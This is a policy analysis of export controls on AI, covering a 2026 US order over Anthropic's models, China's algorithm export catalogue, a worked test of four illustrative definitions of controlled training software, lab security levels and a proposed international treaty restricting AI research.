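Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies the first as a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is the military-intelligence catch-all, which lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military-intelligence users in certain countries. The second provision is an odd basis for the order because the order applied equally to a Canadian programmer and a Russian intelligence officer.

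The most basic objection is that nobody had exported anything. A user of Fable 5 sent a question over the internet and received an answer, while the weights stayed on the company's computers. BIS had told companies for years that remote use of software is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code, and its 2025 rule on weights had placed no new restrictions on remote access. Mayer Brown added that Congress was considering a bill to give BIS authority over remote access, which would be unnecessary if the agency already had that authority.

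The government's best reply concerns distillation, which means asking a model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that foreign laboratories do this. If enough answers can transfer much of a model's ability, then remote access is more than a service. Harvard Law Review answered that an expert can, with much effort, recover something like source code from a compiled program, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes compiled programs. The comparison is persuasive as a reading of the existing text, though a legislator might reasonably decide that distillation is easy enough to justify a new rule.

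Critics also objected that Lutnick had named no controlled item that the models were needed to make. US law defines technology as information "necessary" for developing, producing or using something, and the regulations say "required". Mayer Brown pointed out that the letter did not identify what the models were required for. If officials did not have to identify this, they could call any capable general tool "technology", because it is bound to be useful for making something on the list.

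A narrower order might have met this objection. The worry was about cyberattacks, and the list already covers technology for developing intrusion software. Officials could have argued that some of the model's answers, such as working instructions for a new attack, fell under that entry. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein raised a similar possibility, that individual outputs might count as technology. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls the government's legal authority plausible and the facts murky. But an order about certain answers would not have justified withholding the whole model, and Anthropic would have had to work out which answers it covered.

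A court may never decide these questions. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued to overturn the directive. Its product depended on Fable 5, and some of its developers were Canadians working in Canada, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". The government withdrew the directive a week later, which left little for the court to block.

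The letters did not mention training software, but a similar letter about a laboratory's private training code would be easier to defend. Showing unpublished source code to a foreign engineer is plainly a release under the deemed-export rule, so the government would not need to make an argument about remote access. It would still need a legal ground for requiring a licence. A laboratory that received such a letter might have to lock its foreign engineers out of their own work immediately.

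Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could instead use the holding category that once contained the satellite-image software. BIS would have to publish a technical description, so every developer would know what concerned officials, and the control would expire unless BIS renewed it. Describing the danger in advance takes time that officials may not have in an emergency. To avoid that delay, BIS could let a letter apply for a few weeks while it drafted a public entry.

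### China's list

China controls some AI algorithms by naming what they do. In August 2020 its commerce and science ministries revised the *Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*, which lists technologies that companies may not send abroad or may send only with a licence. The revision added technology that uses data analysis to recommend content to individual users. It also added technology for interactive AI interfaces, including speech recognition.

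The change came while the US government was pressing ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to sell the app's American business. TikTok's value depends heavily on the algorithm that chooses each user's videos, so the new entry gave Beijing a say in any sale that included the algorithm. As with the American letters on chip-design software, the timing suggests that bargaining was at least part of the purpose.

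Unlike entry 0D521, the Chinese entry on recommendations does not require a program to meet several conditions at once, and unlike the US entry on weights, it sets no numerical limit. Online shops, music services and news sites all recommend things by analysing data, so a small Chinese retailer that shares its recommendation system with a foreign partner could need a licence under the same wording as ByteDance. Whether it does in practice depends on how officials apply that wording.

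## Drafting a control on AI training software: a worked test

A drafter can test the wording of a control on training software only once the control has a precise purpose. Suppose a government wants to keep military intelligence agencies in countries under a US arms embargo from training more capable models on the chips they already have. Chip controls limit how many chips those agencies can obtain, but a better training method would help them however many they have. The drafter has to decide which software would help them most, describe it, and find out what else the description covers.

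### The parts, and who has them

General libraries supply the basic operations for building a model and adjusting its weights. Flynn (2020), in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, compared such a library to a "machinist shop" that can make specialised tools. Companies give many of these libraries away, partly because outside programmers then improve them for free and new employees already know how to use them.

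Scaling code divides a training run among many chips, synchronizes them and saves memory, for example by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later. Researchers publish a good deal of this too. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), for instance, covers training large models that use only some of their weights for each piece of text.

Data pipelines collect, clean and filter the text and images that a model learns from. Some cleaning methods and datasets are public, but companies say little about their own methods and data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores AI developers out of 100 for openness. It found that the average score fell from 58 to 40 in a year and that companies were most secretive about training data, computing power and how people use their models. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model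 Transparency Index*, Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second in 2023 to fifth and sixth in 2025 among the six companies scored every year.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on practice tasks. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training strengthens whatever worked. For example, the model might have to build a summary table in a copy of a spreadsheet program, and the grader would compare the result to a correct one. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the business for a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, report typical prices of $200 to $2,000 per task. Exclusive rights cost four or five times as much. Some laboratories build tasks themselves, partly to keep rivals from learning what they are training for. The company Prime Intellect runs a public hub for tasks.

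Finally, laboratories have private settings and methods, which the RAND study *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls "algorithmic insights". Some take tens of thousands of lines of code to implement, while others fit into a few sentences.

| Part | What anyone can get in 2026 | What laboratories keep to themselves |
|---|---|---|
| General libraries | Most of what a developer needs | In-house changes |
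| Scaling code | Packages and papers on very large runs | Versions tuned to their own data centres |
| Data pipelines | Published cleaning methods, some datasets | What they collect, filter and generate |
| Practice tasks | Public hubs, tasks based on known tests | In-house tasks and exclusive purchases |
| Settings and methods | Whatever researchers have published | Choices that worked at full scale |

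The secrets that would help a foreign agency most are largely information rather than software, and most of what people call training software is already public. A drafter who starts from the word "software" will therefore probably control the wrong parts.

### The number of operations belongs to the run

AI rules often set a limit on the operations used to train a model, such as the 10<sup>26</sup> in the rescinded US entry on model weights, 4E091. The total is the number of chips, multiplied by the useful operations each performs per second, multiplied by the length of the run in seconds. At 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second, about 29,000 chips running for 100 days reach the limit:

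29,000 × (4 × 10<sup>14</sup>) × (8.64 × 10<sup>6</sup> seconds) ≈ 10<sup>26</sup>

The same program on 290 chips performs 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 100 days and would need about 27 years to reach 10<sup>26</sup>. The code is identical in both cases, and the user changes only the number of chips in a settings file.

An official can measure a lathe's accuracy before it leaves the factory, but the number of operations that training code performs isn't fixed until somebody runs it. The exporter may not know how many chips the buyer has, and the buyer can add more later.

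A drafter could try to measure how much computing a program saves instead. This is closer to what the government cares about, but the result depends on how people use the program. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that some improvements save more in large runs than in small ones, so a test on a few chips could understate the savings. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) found that one developer can train two models that differ more than 40-fold in how efficiently they turn computing power into test scores. An official would have to decide which result to attribute to the code.

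### Four drafts

The following definitions are illustrations for testing, and nobody has proposed them as law.

- *Illustration 1, the purpose draft:* software for training general-purpose AI models or adapting them by further training.
- *Illustration 2, the large-run draft:* software specially designed for training AI models with 10<sup>26</sup> or more operations.
- *Illustration 3, the chip-count draft:* software able to coordinate 10,000 or more AI chips in one training run.
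- *Illustration 4, the end-use draft:* unpublished source code or information for training AI models, if the exporter knows, or the government has told it, that the recipient will use it to train models for a military intelligence agency in a country under a US arms embargo.

The table applies each draft to nine transfers, on the assumption that the first three drafts require a licence for every destination and, like the American encryption rules of 1996, cover even public code. Restoring the usual exclusion for published software would release the items in the first two rows but would not change the other rows.

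| Transfer | Purpose | Large run | Chip count | End use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General library, posted online | Wrongly caught | Left out | Wrongly caught if it can link enough chips | Left out |
| Scaling package, posted online | Wrongly caught | Unclear | Wrongly caught | Left out |
| University course's private exercises in training a small chatbot, shared with foreign students | Wrongly caught | Left out | Left out | Left out |
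| Hospital's private fine-tuning tool, which includes the scaling package, sent to a partner hospital abroad | Wrongly caught | Left out | Wrongly caught | Left out |
| Laboratory's private code, sent to its London office | Wrongly caught | Probably wrongly caught | Wrongly caught | Left out |
| The same code, sold to a firm known to train models for a forbidden agency | Caught | Probably caught | Caught | Caught |
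| Start-up's private code for efficient small models, limited to 256 chips, sold to that firm | Caught | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Two-page note on a secret method, emailed to that firm | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Laboratory's private code, sold to a trader that hides its links to that firm | Caught | Probably caught | Caught | Missed |

The purpose draft fails because it covers ordinary users. A hospital that adapts a public model to summarise patients' notes is training a general-purpose model, and so is a student who adapts one for homework. Many such users would break the rule without knowing it existed. SIPRI's Kolja Brockmann warns that some companies and researchers might not realise that they are exporters. Exemptions for hospitals and universities would help, but the drafter would then need others for banks, translators, game studios and everyone else who adapts a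 model.

The large-run draft doesn't cover these people, but its coverage depends on what the programmers intended. Developers commonly try an idea in small runs before paying for a large one, often with much of the same code. A laboratory could truthfully say that it designed its program for runs of every size, and an official would have to search old design documents for contrary evidence. The draft also doesn't cover the start-up's code, although a method that gets good results from a few hundred chips may be just what an agency short of chips wants.

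The chip-count draft sets a limit that an engineer can test, but the word "able" makes it too broad. The hospital's tool needs a licence even though the hospital owns only eight chips, because the tool includes a public package that can link thousands. The same is true of any program that includes the package, so a limit that looks narrow could cover a large part of the software industry. A seller could also avoid the licence by adding a check that stops the program at 9,999 chips, and a buyer with the source code could then delete the check.

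The end-use draft does best, though partly because the control in this exercise is aimed at particular users. A government that wanted to slow all Chinese AI development would find it much too narrow. It is the only draft that covers the two-page note, because it applies to information as well as code. It misses the trader because it depends on what the exporter knows. The government could reduce that gap by publishing the names of known front companies and requiring anyone who sells private training code to ask who the end user is. Few sellers would have to ask, because laboratories rarely have reason to sell the code that gives them an advantage.

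The American military-intelligence catch-all already covers the sale of private code to the known supplier, so the draft's main benefit would be clarity. It would limit the licence requirement to work for named kinds of agency, a point that BIS's 2025 statement left unclear. It would also not apply to an engineer who only helps a customer install a free library. A government that wants to control such help should say so explicitly.

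### What a secret method is worth

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods halved the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a roughly threefold gain each year. Unlike a stolen model, which is a single product, a stolen method can improve every model its new owner trains. The RAND team's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival that had obtained the technique before publication would not have gained a working model, but it could have made each of its later models more useful, provided it had the chips, data and engineers to train them.

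Mertens and colleagues tried to measure how much developers' private techniques matter. They compared the scores of 809 language models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. After allowing for computing power and release date, they found that some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others, mainly in smaller models. But among the highest-scoring models, computing power explained 80 to 90 per cent of performance. The computing power used to train models at that level grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period, while methods that spread across the field improved efficiency 7.5-fold.

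These results support the case for control less than the figure of 61 suggests. The researchers' measure of a developer's advantage includes good data, help from stronger models and skilled engineering, and no export rule on code would cover all of these. The results do suggest that secrets matter most to those who want a good model from limited chips, as the agencies in this exercise do. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, however, implies that advances in methods have helped developers with more computing power more than smaller ones. Both could be right, because an average across many methods is little guide to which ones a smaller developer could use.

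The stopping rule for chip controls required an estimate of delay, and a rough one is possible here. Suppose the forbidden agency never obtains a method that halves the computing it needs, but otherwise improves at the average pace, a threefold gain in efficiency each year. It would make up the difference in about eight months, or in about two years if the method cut the need to a tenth.

Other estimates give less time. One comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI. Its paper *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the most efficient model to reach each level of ability and estimates that the computing needed falls 16- to 60-fold a year. At that rate, a secret that halves that need equals only two or three months of progress. These estimates differ too widely for a government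 to promise any particular delay. A laboratory may also have many secrets, whose effects multiply, so losing all of them would matter much more than losing one.

### Why licensing would stop few of the leaks

The evidence that supports controlling secret training methods does not show that a licence requirement would protect them. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that American AI companies are vulnerable to hackers and insiders, who could give Chinese companies access to training methods, data and hardware designs. Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs* recounts the arrest of a Chinese national over the theft of AI code from Google. Such theft was already a crime, and a thief would not have applied for a licence.

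Staff can also pass on methods from memory. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, who thought that some of the most valuable ideas could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. They rated spying through people as highly feasible even for weak adversaries. The sample is small, but A. Q. Khan's career is an older example of the same problem. An export rule can forbid an engineer from explaining a method to a foreign employer, but the employer may need only a hint that a certain approach works.

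Foreign researchers make their own discoveries too. Toner cautioned Congress against assuming that Chinese advances rest solely on theft, because Chinese AI engineers are "genuinely innovative". Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* cites the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. Working with scarce hardware, DeepSeek developed methods that reached leading performance with less computing power than the top laboratories had. The end-use draft could not restrict a method that DeepSeek had published, and Americans can also learn from that method.

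Rediscovering a training method can be cheap. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes a study of the new methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had created about half of those methods with less computing capacity than eight Nvidia H100 chips, which would have cost around $250,000 in mid-2025. It is harder to find out which ideas still work in a very large training run, since many that succeed in small experiments do not. A laboratory's record of what failed at scale may therefore be worth more to a rival than its code, and three of the four drafts don't cover that record.

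A newer difficulty is that AI systems could write the training software themselves. Scher reports that the leading companies are working to automate their own engineers' and researchers' jobs, and thinks AI could do most AI research within several years. A foreign agency with a capable model and enough chips could then ask the model to write the scaling code and suggest training methods. Withholding the original program would achieve little, though restricting the agency's access to chips would still matter.

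A new list entry for training software therefore looks hard to justify for this purpose. It would burden many users without stopping theft, conversation or independent discovery. Clarifying the existing catch-all would be far less burdensome and would cover the deliberate sales that a licensing office can realistically stop.

### Chips, weights and locked doors

In a 2020 paper for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Flynn compared possible control points. Flynn advised against controlling general AI software, untrained algorithms and most datasets, and thought existing rules already covered software and data with specific military uses. Flynn considered chip-making equipment the most promising target. American companies had 47 per cent of the market, Japanese companies 30 per cent and Dutch companies 17 per cent, and the most advanced lithography machines cost $116 million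 each.

Flynn advised against broad new controls on chips until stronger equipment controls were in place, because they might encourage China to make its own chips. Flynn's example was the Sunway TaihuLight, a supercomputer that China built with processors of its own design after export controls kept Intel's out. It was the world's fastest for two years. When the United States imposed its main controls in October 2022, it restricted chips and equipment together.

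The comparison holds up only in part. Flynn described AI programs as narrow tools, each trained on specialised data for a single task, which does not fit today's general-purpose models. Flynn also said little about a laboratory's private training methods, because the argument concerned software that companies wanted to spread. The point about public libraries still holds. A licence requirement for code that the rest of the world can download would mostly hurt the country that imposed it.

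Chips remain the easiest of these to control because officials can count them, and computing power accounts for most of the difference at the top of the field. But chip controls have expanded a great deal, and they don't limit how well someone uses the chips they already have.

Model weights are easier to define than methods, because they are a file that a company can keep on guarded servers. Someone who steals the file can use the model immediately. But controls on models can disrupt ordinary customers, as the June 2026 order to Anthropic showed, and they would not stop an agency from training its own model with a stolen method.

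Governments could instead require laboratories to protect their secrets. The RAND study identifies 44 ways methods could leak and sets out five levels of security, but it does not recommend that governments impose them. The first two levels are mostly precautions that many companies already take. The third adds formal classification of secrets, programmes to detect disloyal staff, and networks divided into separate sections. The authors think a company could reach the third level and still operate like an ordinary business.

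The top two levels would change how researchers work. At the fifth, members of one team do not know who works on another. If a researcher needs another team's result, two members of that team prepare a summary without the sensitive details, a security officer reviews it, and staff hand it over on a storage device at a fixed place. Nobody may work on the secret methods from home. These precautions would slow research considerably, and some might be impossible without government help.

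A duty at the third level would suit this purpose better than any of the list entries. It would apply to a few companies, which would identify their own secrets, so no official would need to define training software for everyone. The hospital and the university would not have to do anything. The duty addresses theft and careless talk, which licensing misses. It would not stop a company from selling its code, so the end-use rule would still be necessary.

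Security duties can creep as well, for example if a regulator extends them from the largest laboratories to start-ups, or from secret methods to ordinary engineering. A drafter could restrict the duty to companies that train models using more than a stated number of operations, since that threshold would apply to training runs the company itself carries out. The threshold would need regular review, for the same reasons that the old limits on computer speed did.

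### Treaties that would restrict the research itself

Some proposals go much further because they aim to stop everyone from developing superintelligence, not just to keep methods from a rival. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposes that countries halt dangerous AI development by capping computing power. MIRI's technical governance team later concluded that a cap was not enough. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts an agreement, led by the United States and China, that also restricts research.

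Their draft would ban new training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10<sup>22</sup>. Groups of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s would have to be kept in monitored facilities. They calculate that 16 H100s could reach the lower limit in about a week but would need two years to reach the upper one.

They restrict research because better methods would undermine these limits. If the computing needed for a given result falls threefold a year, then after about two and a half years a single H100 could do what 16 can do today. Inspectors would have to search for ever smaller groups of chips and eventually for home computers, which the authors consider morally undesirable even if it were possible. Progress can also come suddenly. They cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut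 the computing needed about sevenfold.

Officials had to keep raising the old limits on computer speed. With AI, dangerous training would fall below the limit, so officials would have to lower it or control something earlier in the process. Given MIRI's purpose, extending controls from chips to research closes a gap. It also shows how a control on a few thousand data centres can lead, by reasonable steps, to a control on ideas.

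Article VIII of the draft restricts four kinds of research:

1. methods that would greatly improve general-purpose AI or greatly reduce the computing it needs;
2. methods for training outside monitored facilities or evading the limits;
3. advances in making AI chips;
4. designs for better or more efficient AI chips.

An international body would decide which of this research to ban and which to allow under monitoring. Governments would have to stop people from assisting the banned research, including by teaching or publishing it. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

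This text would leave most of the nine transfers largely unaffected. The hospital could develop its tool, and the students could train their small chatbot. But the university could not teach a banned method, and the public scaling package's developers might have to abandon an improvement that helped people train models across scattered computers. Publication, which protects code under ordinary export rules, would itself become an offence.

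The authors want the restrictions to be as narrow as possible and list activities that would stay legal. The test of whether research would "materially advance" towards superintelligence is difficult to apply because nobody can measure that beforehand. Scher's later paper concedes that predicting where research will lead is inherently difficult. The international body could also change the definitions, and the authors expect it might need to add approaches to AI other than today's. Creep would be easier to see if the body had to publish a reason for each addition, and if each addition expired unless members renewed it.

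American law would add another obstacle. The paper cites the Atomic Energy Act, under which information about designing nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it. No court has definitively settled whether that rule is constitutional. The government dropped its 1979 case against *The Progressive*, a magazine planning to publish an article on the hydrogen bomb, before the Supreme Court could decide. A ban on publishing AI methods would cover a much larger and more public field.

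Verification would be harder than for chips. Scher lists 28 possible measures, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, and AI systems that read a laboratory's code and report only violations. One of the more practical is to check each run in a monitored data centre for unfamiliar methods. A secret team could still invent a method on eight chips, but it could not use it on the large clusters without risking discovery. For this check to work, the reviewing system would have to recognise a disguised method, and inspectors would have to know that the code they saw was the code that ran.

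Scher guesses that criminalising the research would cut the effort devoted to it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. MIRI's team accepts that the political will for its agreement does not yet exist. Scher names the Wassenaar Arrangement's 2013 entry on intrusion software as the closest precedent for an international export control on a category of software. Members had to amend that entry four years later.
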